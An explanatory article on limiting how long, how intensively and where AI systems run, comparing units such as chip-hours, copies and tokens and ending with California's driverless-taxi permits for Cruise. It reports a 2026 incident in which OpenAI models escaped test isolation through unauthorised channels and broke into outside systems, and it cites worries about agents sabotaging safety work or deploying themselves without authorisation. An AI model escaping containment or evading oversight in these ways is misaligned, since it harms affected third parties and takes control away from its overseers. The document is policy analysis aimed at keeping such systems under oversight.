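# Limits on how long, how intensively and where AI systems may run

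## What it means to limit the running of AI systems

An operating limit is a rule on how long, how intensively or where an artificial intelligence (AI) system may run. Governments have set similar rules for factory workers, lorry drivers and fishing boats. During 2026 the idea became more central to the debate over AI, because the companies with the most capable systems had begun using them to build their successors, and many of their staff asked for a way to slow that down. People who write or judge such limits need to understand what happens when an AI system runs.

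### How an AI system runs

The core of an AI system is a model, which is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training creates or alters the model. Engineers repeatedly feed it text and other data and adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. In a 2024 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the first phase of training alone could take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. He said the model was then tuned on human ratings and put through a series of tests.

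Inference is running a trained model to do work. When someone asks a chatbot a question, chips in a data centre (a building full of such chips, with the power and cooling they need) use the model's numbers to calculate a reply. People in the field call the processing power used for training or inference "compute". Much of the same hardware can do either job, so an outsider who sees only that a data centre is drawing power cannot tell which one it is doing.

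A finished model is a file, so a company can load it onto many sets of chips and run as many copies at once as it has chips for. Each copy can serve a different customer or work on a different part of one large job.

An AI agent works towards a goal without a person directing each step, unlike early chatbots, which answered and then waited for the next question. For example, an agent can write a program, run it, check the result and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that hand hours of work to other agents. It also cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete. In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later the best model could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it succeeded only about half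 the time. The agent itself can take much less time than a person. In one case Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which Anthropic estimates would have taken a person two to three days.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how the number of copies and their running time combine. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in safety research, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress as the share closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the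 result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the experiment falls well short of showing that agents can do research unaided. The 800-hour total matters most for drafting a limit, because it can be split among copies. A single agent would need 33 days without a break, while eight agents, for example, would need a little over four days, at the same cost of about $22 per agent-hour.

It also matters who a model runs for. Public release makes it available to customers, while internal deployment is its use within the company that made it, whether or not a public release follows. Companies decide on the two separately. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability reached so far) and paused the general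 release of new ones. Internal use is harder to observe and may have larger consequences, since staff use new models for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they launch it.

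### What a limit can restrict

A limit on duration sets how long a system may run. For example, an agent might work for eight hours and then wait until a person has reviewed what it did. A limit on intensity sets how much may run at once, so a company might run no more than a thousand copies of a model at a time. A limit on place sets where a system may run. A taxi firm, for example, might run its driverless cars in the business district but not past schools.

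Limits on duration and intensity are hard to separate. The eight-hour rule achieves little if the company can start a new copy when the first one stops, or run a hundred copies from the start. A hundred agents would have finished the 800-hour experiment in eight hours.

Limits on place can apply to a street, a country or a computer network. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company that keeps an agent off the open internet during a test also limits where it can run. Some rules combine different kinds of limit. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would bar a new model from specified work for a fixed number of days after training.

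Unlike a limit on running, a training compute threshold classifies models by how much computation was used to train them. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on duties such as testing or reporting. Once the developer has met those duties, the threshold by itself doesn't limit how many copies run or for how long. As agents do more of the work, the threshold leaves more AI activity unrestricted, because another 800 hours of inference don't change a model's training compute.

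A ban on building data centres restricts the supply of compute in later years but leaves every existing site free to run day and night, so it is not an operating limit either. In November, voters backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The Center, a non-profit, doubts that such measures will do much about the gravest risks. Builders can move to another state or country, and engineers can get more capability from existing compute by writing more efficient algorithms. Moving a restricted activity to a firm, site or country that the limit does not cover is usually called leakage, and it can happen with operating limits too.

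### Reasons for limits

One reason to limit the running of AI systems is to give people time to check their work. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. A company in that position can slow the AI down, accept its work unchecked, or have another AI check it. Anthropic has partly taken the last option. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company's retrospective test suggested that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. An operating limit forces the company to slow the AI down instead. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which predates the current models, warned that automating AI development could weaken human oversight and make accidents and misuse harder to identify, and that agents might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised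 internal deployment.

A delay is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and Amodei has changed his mind about whether anyone could. When others called for a pause in 2023, he saw nothing useful to do with it. He thought the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones, and that studying them for that purpose was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that current models reveal a great deal about how training goes wrong. In his view, an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their makers intend) before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't estimate by how much, and he runs a company with a lead to protect. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and doesn't sell AI models, holds a similar view. He wants the race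 slowed while models are around the human level, so that companies can test the models and check their work, and he thinks disaster is more likely than not without that extra time.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own successors, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. This has not fully happened. Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without people but might be able to in the near future. AI already speeds up AI development, though estimates of how much vary. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's own indicators are higher and deserve less weight. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates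 the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower.

Limiting how much AI systems may run could slow AI research that the systems carry out themselves. In answering a different question, Anthropic argues that most research progress depends on how fast a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once. If AI systems took over the whole process, it argues, the pace would depend entirely on the compute available to them and on how quickly they found efficiencies. Human effort would then no longer limit the pace, and the supply of compute would be one of the few remaining limits. A rule about public release does not restrict that supply. Most people who make this argument want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of capabilities without stopping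 it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Where AI steers machines among people, the reason for limits is that passers-by have not agreed to take part in a trial. A regulator may therefore want an operator to show that its vehicles drive safely on quiet roads in daylight before they drive on crowded ones at night. It can then loosen the limit as the vehicles' safety record grows.

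Another reason to limit how much AI systems run is that data centres use electricity their neighbours also need. Campaigners have complained of rising utility bills, noise and environmental damage, and the White House asked Congress in its March legislative framework to keep electricity costs from surging, as the Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But limits designed to protect the grid don't necessarily help people oversee AI. If a data centre slows down on the hottest afternoon of the year and makes up the work overnight, the grid benefits, but a reviewer arriving in the morning has just as much to check.

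### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of several of its models behind controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The main driver was a research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI used it only internally, so a rule that took effect at public release would not have covered it. OpenAI had set its own limit on where the models could operate, and its agents, rather than its staff, broke that limit.

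Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI case and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident does not establish it, though it does show that a company's own containment measures may fail.

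The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison counted 1,171 signatures in an early copy and 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world might need the option to buy time but lacks the tools to do so. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, but it leaves open what such a tool would count, whom it would bind and who would check. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like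 laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

On 4 August, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as grounds for mandatory rules in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, the US government had already interfered with the running of particular models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another.

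In the elections of 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they take control in January. It is uncertain how much AI influenced the result. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the Center for AI Safety points out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. President Trump prefers what he calls self-policing, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. The voting thresholds in Congress favour him. Wiblin notes that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats must win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need eleven Republicans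 in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals at the start of December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted a "kill switch" to ensure that companies could stop their systems. None of these proposals would limit how many hours a company may run its systems, how much compute it may use or how many copies it may run.

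An operating limit puts whoever keeps it at a disadvantage, so no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Breaches are also hard to detect from outside. Anthropic judges training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a few hundred extra copies of a finished model would presumably be even easier to hide.

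## Choosing what to count: hours, chip-hours, copies or output

An operating limit needs a unit, and most of the obvious units leave the operator a way to do as much work as before. A simple identity shows why:

work done = copies × speed per copy × hours

Speed here means how much work one copy does in an hour. A rule that fixes only one of these quantities lets the operator raise another.

### Clock hours

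Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an AI system day and night, for a total of 24,000 copy-hours a day. If a new rule limits the system to 12 hours a day, the operator can run 2,000 copies for those 12 hours and still get 24,000 copy-hours. Fishing fleets have made a similar substitution, turning to bigger boats when they had fewer days at sea. A limit on hours therefore reduces the work only if the operator can't get chips for the extra 1,000 copies.

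Extra copies don't always make up for lost hours. Two thousand copies can search twice as much code for a fault as one thousand, but a job that takes one copy 20 hours will still run into a second day if each step depends on the one before. The operator can recover some of that time by giving each copy more chips so that it works faster.

Chips are scarce in the short run, because a company has only the chips it has already bought or rented. Over a year or two they are much less scarce. Total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. An operator whose fleet grew at that pace would need seven months to make up for losing half its hours. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown a little more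 slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also published by Epoch. Operators can also look for capacity elsewhere, since most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Even an operator who can get the extra chips has to pay for them. Suppose, again for illustration, that owning a chip costs $24 a day whether or not it runs. If a rule limits each chip to 12 hours a day, an operator who doubles the fleet to keep up the work pays $48 for the same 24 chip-hours, or $2 an hour instead of $1, plus roughly the same electricity bill. The rule then makes AI work more expensive without reducing it, and the richest companies can most easily afford the increase. It also gives every owner of idle chips a reason to rent them out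 overnight to someone the rule doesn't cover.

The main attraction of clock hours is that start and stop times are easy to record. They work best where something physical limits the number of copies and their speed. A driverless taxi needs a car and must obey the speed limit, so a ban on night driving does reduce night driving. If the rule applies to a named model, an operator could get around it by running that model by day and a slightly retuned version by night. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate the developer or the whole family of models in such cases.

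### Chip-hours and H100-equivalent hours

A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. A thousand chips running for 24 hours and 2,000 chips running for 12 hours both use 24,000 chip-hours, so the operator gains nothing by packing the work into a shorter day. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of every job it runs, with the chip-hours and the type of chip. (Some sources say GPU-hour, after the graphics processors that do most of this work.)

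The rule first has to define an AI chip. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that such a count includes the chips that run car engines and washing machines. A minimum performance level would exclude those, but operators could then use large numbers of chips just below it. With that risk in mind, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of US capacity. ChinaTalk considers a concentration of the best chips more worrying than large numbers of weak ones.

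The easiest way around a cap on AI chip-hours is to buy better chips, because an hour on the newest chip counts the same as an hour on one several years old. Counting in H100-equivalent hours is meant to fix this. The usual method, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from Epoch, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A chip twice as fast as the H100 by this measure uses two H100-equivalent hours for every hour it runs.

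Peak speed is a poor guide to how much work an agent gets done. An agent repeatedly rereads a long record of what it has read and done, so the chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as much as its arithmetic. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes an Epoch index that accounts for all three. By that index, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6 times, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The ratio of the two is about 1.8, so a cap fixed in peak-speed H100-equivalents would have let an average fleet do nearly 80% more agent work by the end of the year, with no change in the count.

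For a single operator the gap can be wider. In the index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200 but a much smaller lead in peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's data. The projected gain per chip from the next generation, Vera Rubin, is only 2.2-fold. These are modelled figures, and when Epoch tested a GB300 on a real model, the chip handled about half the predicted traffic. Some newer designs don't fit the conversion at all. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that a single operation on some chips does more than one on a GPU, so their speeds are measured in different units of work.

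A careful drafter would therefore set separate conversion ratios for training and inference. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use, which would at least let outsiders dispute them.

### Copies

A cap on copies addresses the fear that many agents will act together, as they did in the OpenAI incident in July. But copies are hard to count. One model loaded on a set of chips can serve many requests at once, so it makes more sense to count working agents than loaded files. Agents also start other agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes an agent that researches an investment and calls in a sub-agent to compare the company with its peers. If operators are allowed to count that pair as one copy, they can stay within almost any cap.

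A copy cap also fails to limit how fast each copy runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a case in which each task takes 100 times as much inference. The same chips can then run a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, they do about the same amount of work each day. Within the limits of the hardware, an operator can also run half as many copies at twice the speed.

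### Tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. Providers already count tokens to bill customers. A limit on tokens comes closest to limiting output, and it suits a company that wants its AI to write no more code than its staff can read.

For other purposes, the count depends on which tokens are included. An agent's input at each step includes what it has accumulated so far. Epoch's standard request, for example, has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones. A rule would record about 263,000 tokens for this request if it counted everything the model reads, but only about 1,000 if it counted just the new tokens. Such requests are now the ordinary case, since agent work dominates commercial inference traffic, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

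An operator can stay under a token cap by switching to a more capable model that needs fewer attempts. It can also use the chips for training, which a count of tokens served doesn't include. A cap designed for chatbots would be far too low for agents, which use about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to figures Koparkar cites.

### Electricity

Electricity is the easiest unit to check from outside, because an inspector can read a meter without access to the company's software. But the meter doesn't show what the chips are doing, and much of the power never reaches them. To estimate a whole site's power use, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' use by 1.82 to account for the other computing equipment, then by the ratio of the building's total power use to that of its computing equipment. That ratio averaged 1.14 at specialised AI sites in 2023, which means one megawatt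 at the chips is about 2.1 megawatts at the meter. The average for all US data centres was 1.43, so an operator who moved from an average building to a specialised one could run a quarter more equipment on the same supply.

New chips loosen an electricity cap much further. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, in Nvidia's own results on a benchmark for agents, the GB300 delivered 20 times the H200's performance per megawatt. An electricity cap is therefore a weak way to slow AI research, though it is the right tool for protecting the grid.

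### Time without a human check

Unlike the other quantities, the longest stretch an agent may work unattended limits how far the agent can go wrong before somebody looks, not the total amount of work. The operator measures it as the time between one recorded human decision and the next.

Speed undermines this limit too. At the speed Claude traced the fault in Anthropic's training jobs, an AI would do eight to twelve days of a person's work in eight hours, and the reviewer would have to read all of it. This is one case, which Anthropic chose to publish, but it suggests that a time limit should come with a ceiling on tokens or actions between reviews. The rule also has to treat a chain of agents as one agent. Otherwise an agent can write up its notes just before the time runs out and hand them to a new copy, which starts with a full allowance. The records would also show full compliance if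 a reviewer approved everything without reading it.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Even a well-chosen compute cap allows more work over time as engineers get more out of each chip-hour. If efficiency triples in a year, the cap must fall by two thirds to hold the work constant, for example from 900,000 chip-hours a month to 300,000. If efficiency rises steadily at that illustrative rate and the regulator resets the cap only once a year, operators will do about 82% more work over the year than the regulator intended. The excess falls to about 33% with a reset every six months and about 15% with a reset every quarter. Casper and colleagues recommend quarterly or six-monthly reviews for the thresholds they discuss.

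The rate at which efficiency grows is much less certain. Nvidia got 2.7 times the performance from the same hardware through software improvements alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Converting to H100-equivalents doesn't account for this kind of gain, because the chip hasn't changed. Estimates for new hardware vary more widely. Koparkar, who writes for Nvidia, reports that Vera Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 systems, whereas Epoch's model gives a gain of 2.2 times per chip. The units differ, but for both figures to hold on the same work, a Rubin chip would have to draw about a fourteenth of the power of its predecessor. More likely, Nvidia chose the conditions most favorable to its new product. A regulator would cut the cap far too much by relying on Nvidia's 30-fold figure, and hardly at all by ignoring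 software gains. It would be safer to run the same tasks on the operators' own systems at each review and adjust the cap according to the results.

That would hold the quantity of work constant but not its value, since a better model achieves more with the same number of tokens. Cutting a laboratory's compute also slows its progress by less than the size of the cut suggests, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last one, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes.

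### Why training compute is no longer enough

Training compute thresholds count floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations a chip performs. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Such thresholds made sense while a model's ability depended mainly on its training, but developers can now also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task.

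In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it is given 10,000 times as much inference. He cites earlier research that found that a tenfold increase in inference can be worth a threefold to tenfold increase in training compute. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so it could be worth anywhere from about 80 to 10,000 times the training compute, a range that includes Ord's figure of 1,000. However, the gain often levels off after the first few tenfold increases. Nobody would pay for that much inference on every task, but the danger is that someone might pay for it on a small number of important ones.

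Ord doesn't conclude that governments should drop the thresholds. Models with the most training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable ones will probably still exceed the thresholds. He suggests adding a lower threshold for models whose developers have prepared them for heavy inference, or testing what a model can do when given plenty of compute. Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is also based on the model's ability. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, it would base common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

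Inference can also be part of making a new model. A company can have a model work at length on hard problems and then train a successor to produce the same answers quickly. Ord notes that this inference counts as training compute under the EU's rules, but that the duties begin only when the company puts the model on the EU market. A company could repeat the cycle many times internally before then. A cap on H100-equivalent hours would cover every round, whether the company called the work training or inference.

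### What the accounts must settle

How well a count works depends on the rules for what it includes. Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for the cost of developing models, but an operator under a running limit has the same reasons as a developer to count narrowly. Their main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, leaving out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train it. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and discarded versions. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for proposing to leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations.

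Repetition matters even more when agents are running. A chip may drop an agent's record from memory to make room for other users, then have to recalculate it. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a fully busy chip may be doing little useful work. WEKA sells equipment meant to reduce this waste, but the point is sound. If operators could subtract repeated work, inspectors would have to argue about the purpose of every calculation. It is simpler to count every hour and leave the operator to absorb the waste.

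Idle time is harder to account for. Dean and Larsen count chips as idle if they are held in reserve, out of service or in new racks that have not started work. In their example company, 7% of compute is idle. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would be 7,000 chips, enough for a serious research programme if they were actually in use. The accounts should therefore treat every installed chip as running unless the operator can show that it wasn't.

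Some jobs serve two purposes. In the same example, 2% of the company's compute both answers customers' questions and produces training material. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work only if it doesn't make the model more capable. These rules avoid arguments about percentages, but they penalise safety research that also improves capabilities.

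Operators also share hardware. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the compute involved at up to roughly 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch considers it debatable whether that compute is OpenAI's. If neither company has to count it, a limit on OpenAI would miss a large amount of the compute used to run its models. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer in such cases. They also recommend separate thresholds for money and compute, since a company that buys a service may not know how many chips it used but will have an invoice showing what it paid.

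A limit needs these accounts whichever unit it counts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a delay on internal deployment depends on them, because a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. He reports only medium confidence in his case, but the identity supports it. Copies and speed both depend on chips, so an inspector who can't account for the chips can't rule out extra work.

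| Purpose of the limit | Unit that suits it | What the rule also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give people time to check an agent's work | Longest unattended stretch | A ceiling on tokens or actions between reviews, covering any agents that take over the job |
| Keep AI-written code or text within what staff can read | New tokens written | A separate limit on training |
| Slow research done by AI systems | H100-equivalent hours spent on that research | Separate ratios for training and inference, and a review every quarter |
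| Slow down one site for a few weeks | Chip-hours | A ban on swapping chips or moving the work elsewhere |
| Keep a group of agents small enough to contain | Copies running at once | A count that includes sub-agents, and a compute limit for each copy |
| Protect passers-by from driverless vehicles | Clock hours and number of vehicles | Named streets and driving conditions |
| Protect the electricity supply | Electricity used at peak times | A meter reading for each hour |

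## Limits on hours, numbers and places already in force

Public records show in detail how California has limited driverless taxis. Since 2022 state officials have restricted the taxis' hours, speeds, streets and numbers. They have relaxed some of those limits, tightened others and stopped one company's service.

Two California agencies share control of driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether a company's cars can drive safely on public roads, and approves the hours, streets, speeds and weather in which they may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates businesses that carry passengers, and a company also needs its permit before charging for driverless rides. Cities can enforce traffic law, but they can't decide how many driverless taxis operate on their streets, or when.

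### Cruise's night permit

On 2 June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the state's first permit for paid driverless rides, for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the CPUC's *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*, Cruise could offer rides in its fleet of 30 electric cars on select streets in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could go no faster than 30 miles per hour and had to stay off the road in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), the service area left out the dense downtown core, and the cars had to avoid active railway crossings and lanes with light rail.

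Cruise had proposed these conditions itself, but it could not change the hours, area, type of road, speed range or weather until the CPUC approved a new passenger safety plan. Cruise and several trade groups asked the CPUC to drop this requirement, which Cruise said was new and did nothing for passengers' safety, but the CPUC kept it. When the operator proposes the first limit, a regulator does not have to guess what the system can do, but that limit probably restricts the operator little.

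The CPUC was cautious because it had little evidence. Self-driving cars had covered fewer than two million miles in its pilot passenger programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that. Its staff wrote that they could not describe the cars' net effect on safety. They worried in particular about cars that stop in a traffic lane to pick people up, since near misses don't appear in collision records. Limiting the cars to quiet hours and low speeds reduced the harm a mistake could do while the data came in.

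Cruise's permit did not limit the size of its fleet. Cruise had proposed 30 cars, and San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles all wanted the company to seek approval before adding more. The California Public Utilities Commission agreed that scale could affect safety, but found nothing in the programme's rules that required a new filing for extra cars. Cruise could have doubled its 240 car-hours a night (30 cars working eight hours each) by adding another 30 cars, although it had promised to consult staff about such changes.

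The night limit also applied only to paid driverless rides. By 2023 Cruise could give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). It could also charge at any hour if a safety driver was in the car. A driverless car poses the same risk to a cyclist whether or not its passenger has paid. The limit therefore restricted Cruise's income more than it protected other road users, though a company will presumably run fewer cars when it can't charge for rides.

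### The extension to all hours

In December 2022 Cruise applied to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco, day and night, at up to 35 miles per hour. The city's transport agencies objected. Between 29 May and 31 December, callers to the 911 emergency line had reported 92 cases of driverless cars stopping where they shouldn't, and the large majority involved Cruise. Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail vehicles, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city asked the CPUC to keep the paid service out of downtown and out of peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. It also wanted the public to have at least 30 days to review performance data before any expansion.

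In a draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), dated 29 June, the staff called the incidents concerning but refused to limit hours, area or fleet size. The programme's rules, which the commission had adopted in 2020, did not set out any progression from a small service to a large one, and the DMV had already approved the wider service on technical grounds. Cruise likewise argued that the performance of its cars was the DMV's business and that traffic violations were the city's. But the cities had complained a year earlier that nobody could cite a driverless car for a moving violation. Each authority could refer the problem to another, and none was responsible for deciding how many stalled cars buses and fire engines could cope with.

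San Francisco calculated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than average human drivers. The staff replied that six months and an estimated 790,000 miles were too little to support the comparison, and that a safety driver had been in the car in three of the four collisions the city seemed to rely on. They were right about the statistics, because a count of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter of the observed rate to two and a half times that rate. But the same uncertainty that now justified removing the night limit had justified imposing it a year earlier. The California Public Utilities Commission also gave weight to Cruise's own record of five collisions under the paid permit, none with injuries, which was another very small sample.

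The commissioners voted three to one on 10 August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Commissioner John Reynolds said that day that the CPUC did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The city asked for a stay.

The decision depended on what each side had to prove. The CPUC had declined in 2020 to set performance targets, so Cruise needed a complete and reasonable safety plan, while the city needed evidence strong enough to overturn a draft. Anyone writing a limit for AI agents could avoid this by stating from the start what would loosen it, such as a set number of hours of supervised work with no more than a set number of serious errors. The operator would then have a reason to collect the data, because the limit would stay without it.

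### Half the fleet, then none of it

Later in August, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately until the agency had finished its investigation and the company had taken corrective action, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, with two recent crashes under investigation, according to the Associated Press report *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, published by KQED.

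This limit capped the number of copies separately for day and night, which closed the gap in the 2022 permit. It was still generous. If night meant the same eight hours as before, Cruise could run 1,200 car-hours at night and 800 by day, for a total more than eight times what its original 30 cars could do. Cruise agreed to the reduction without a formal order, presumably because the DMV could suspend its permit.

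On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, 75 days after the vote on fares, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, with no end date. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, the company had misrepresented safety information, and its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's right to carry passengers, paying or not, and Cruise said it would stop all driverless operations in the city, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

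None of the grounds for the suspension concerned hours, streets or fleet size. The night permit had excluded the downtown core, but it would not necessarily have prevented the crash, because Cruise had been free to send driverless cars there without charging fares. David Chiu, the city attorney, said that the suspension vindicated the city's warnings. Peter Finn of the Teamsters union thought it came too late, and that regulators should have made sure the cars were safe before the public encountered them.

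Much of the harm to Cruise came from how it handled the evidence. The DMV told Bloomberg that Cruise had originally withheld the part of the video in which its car dragged the woman, according to Smart Cities Dive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, says it did not discover that Cruise had also left details out of its crash reports until it had requested and watched the video.

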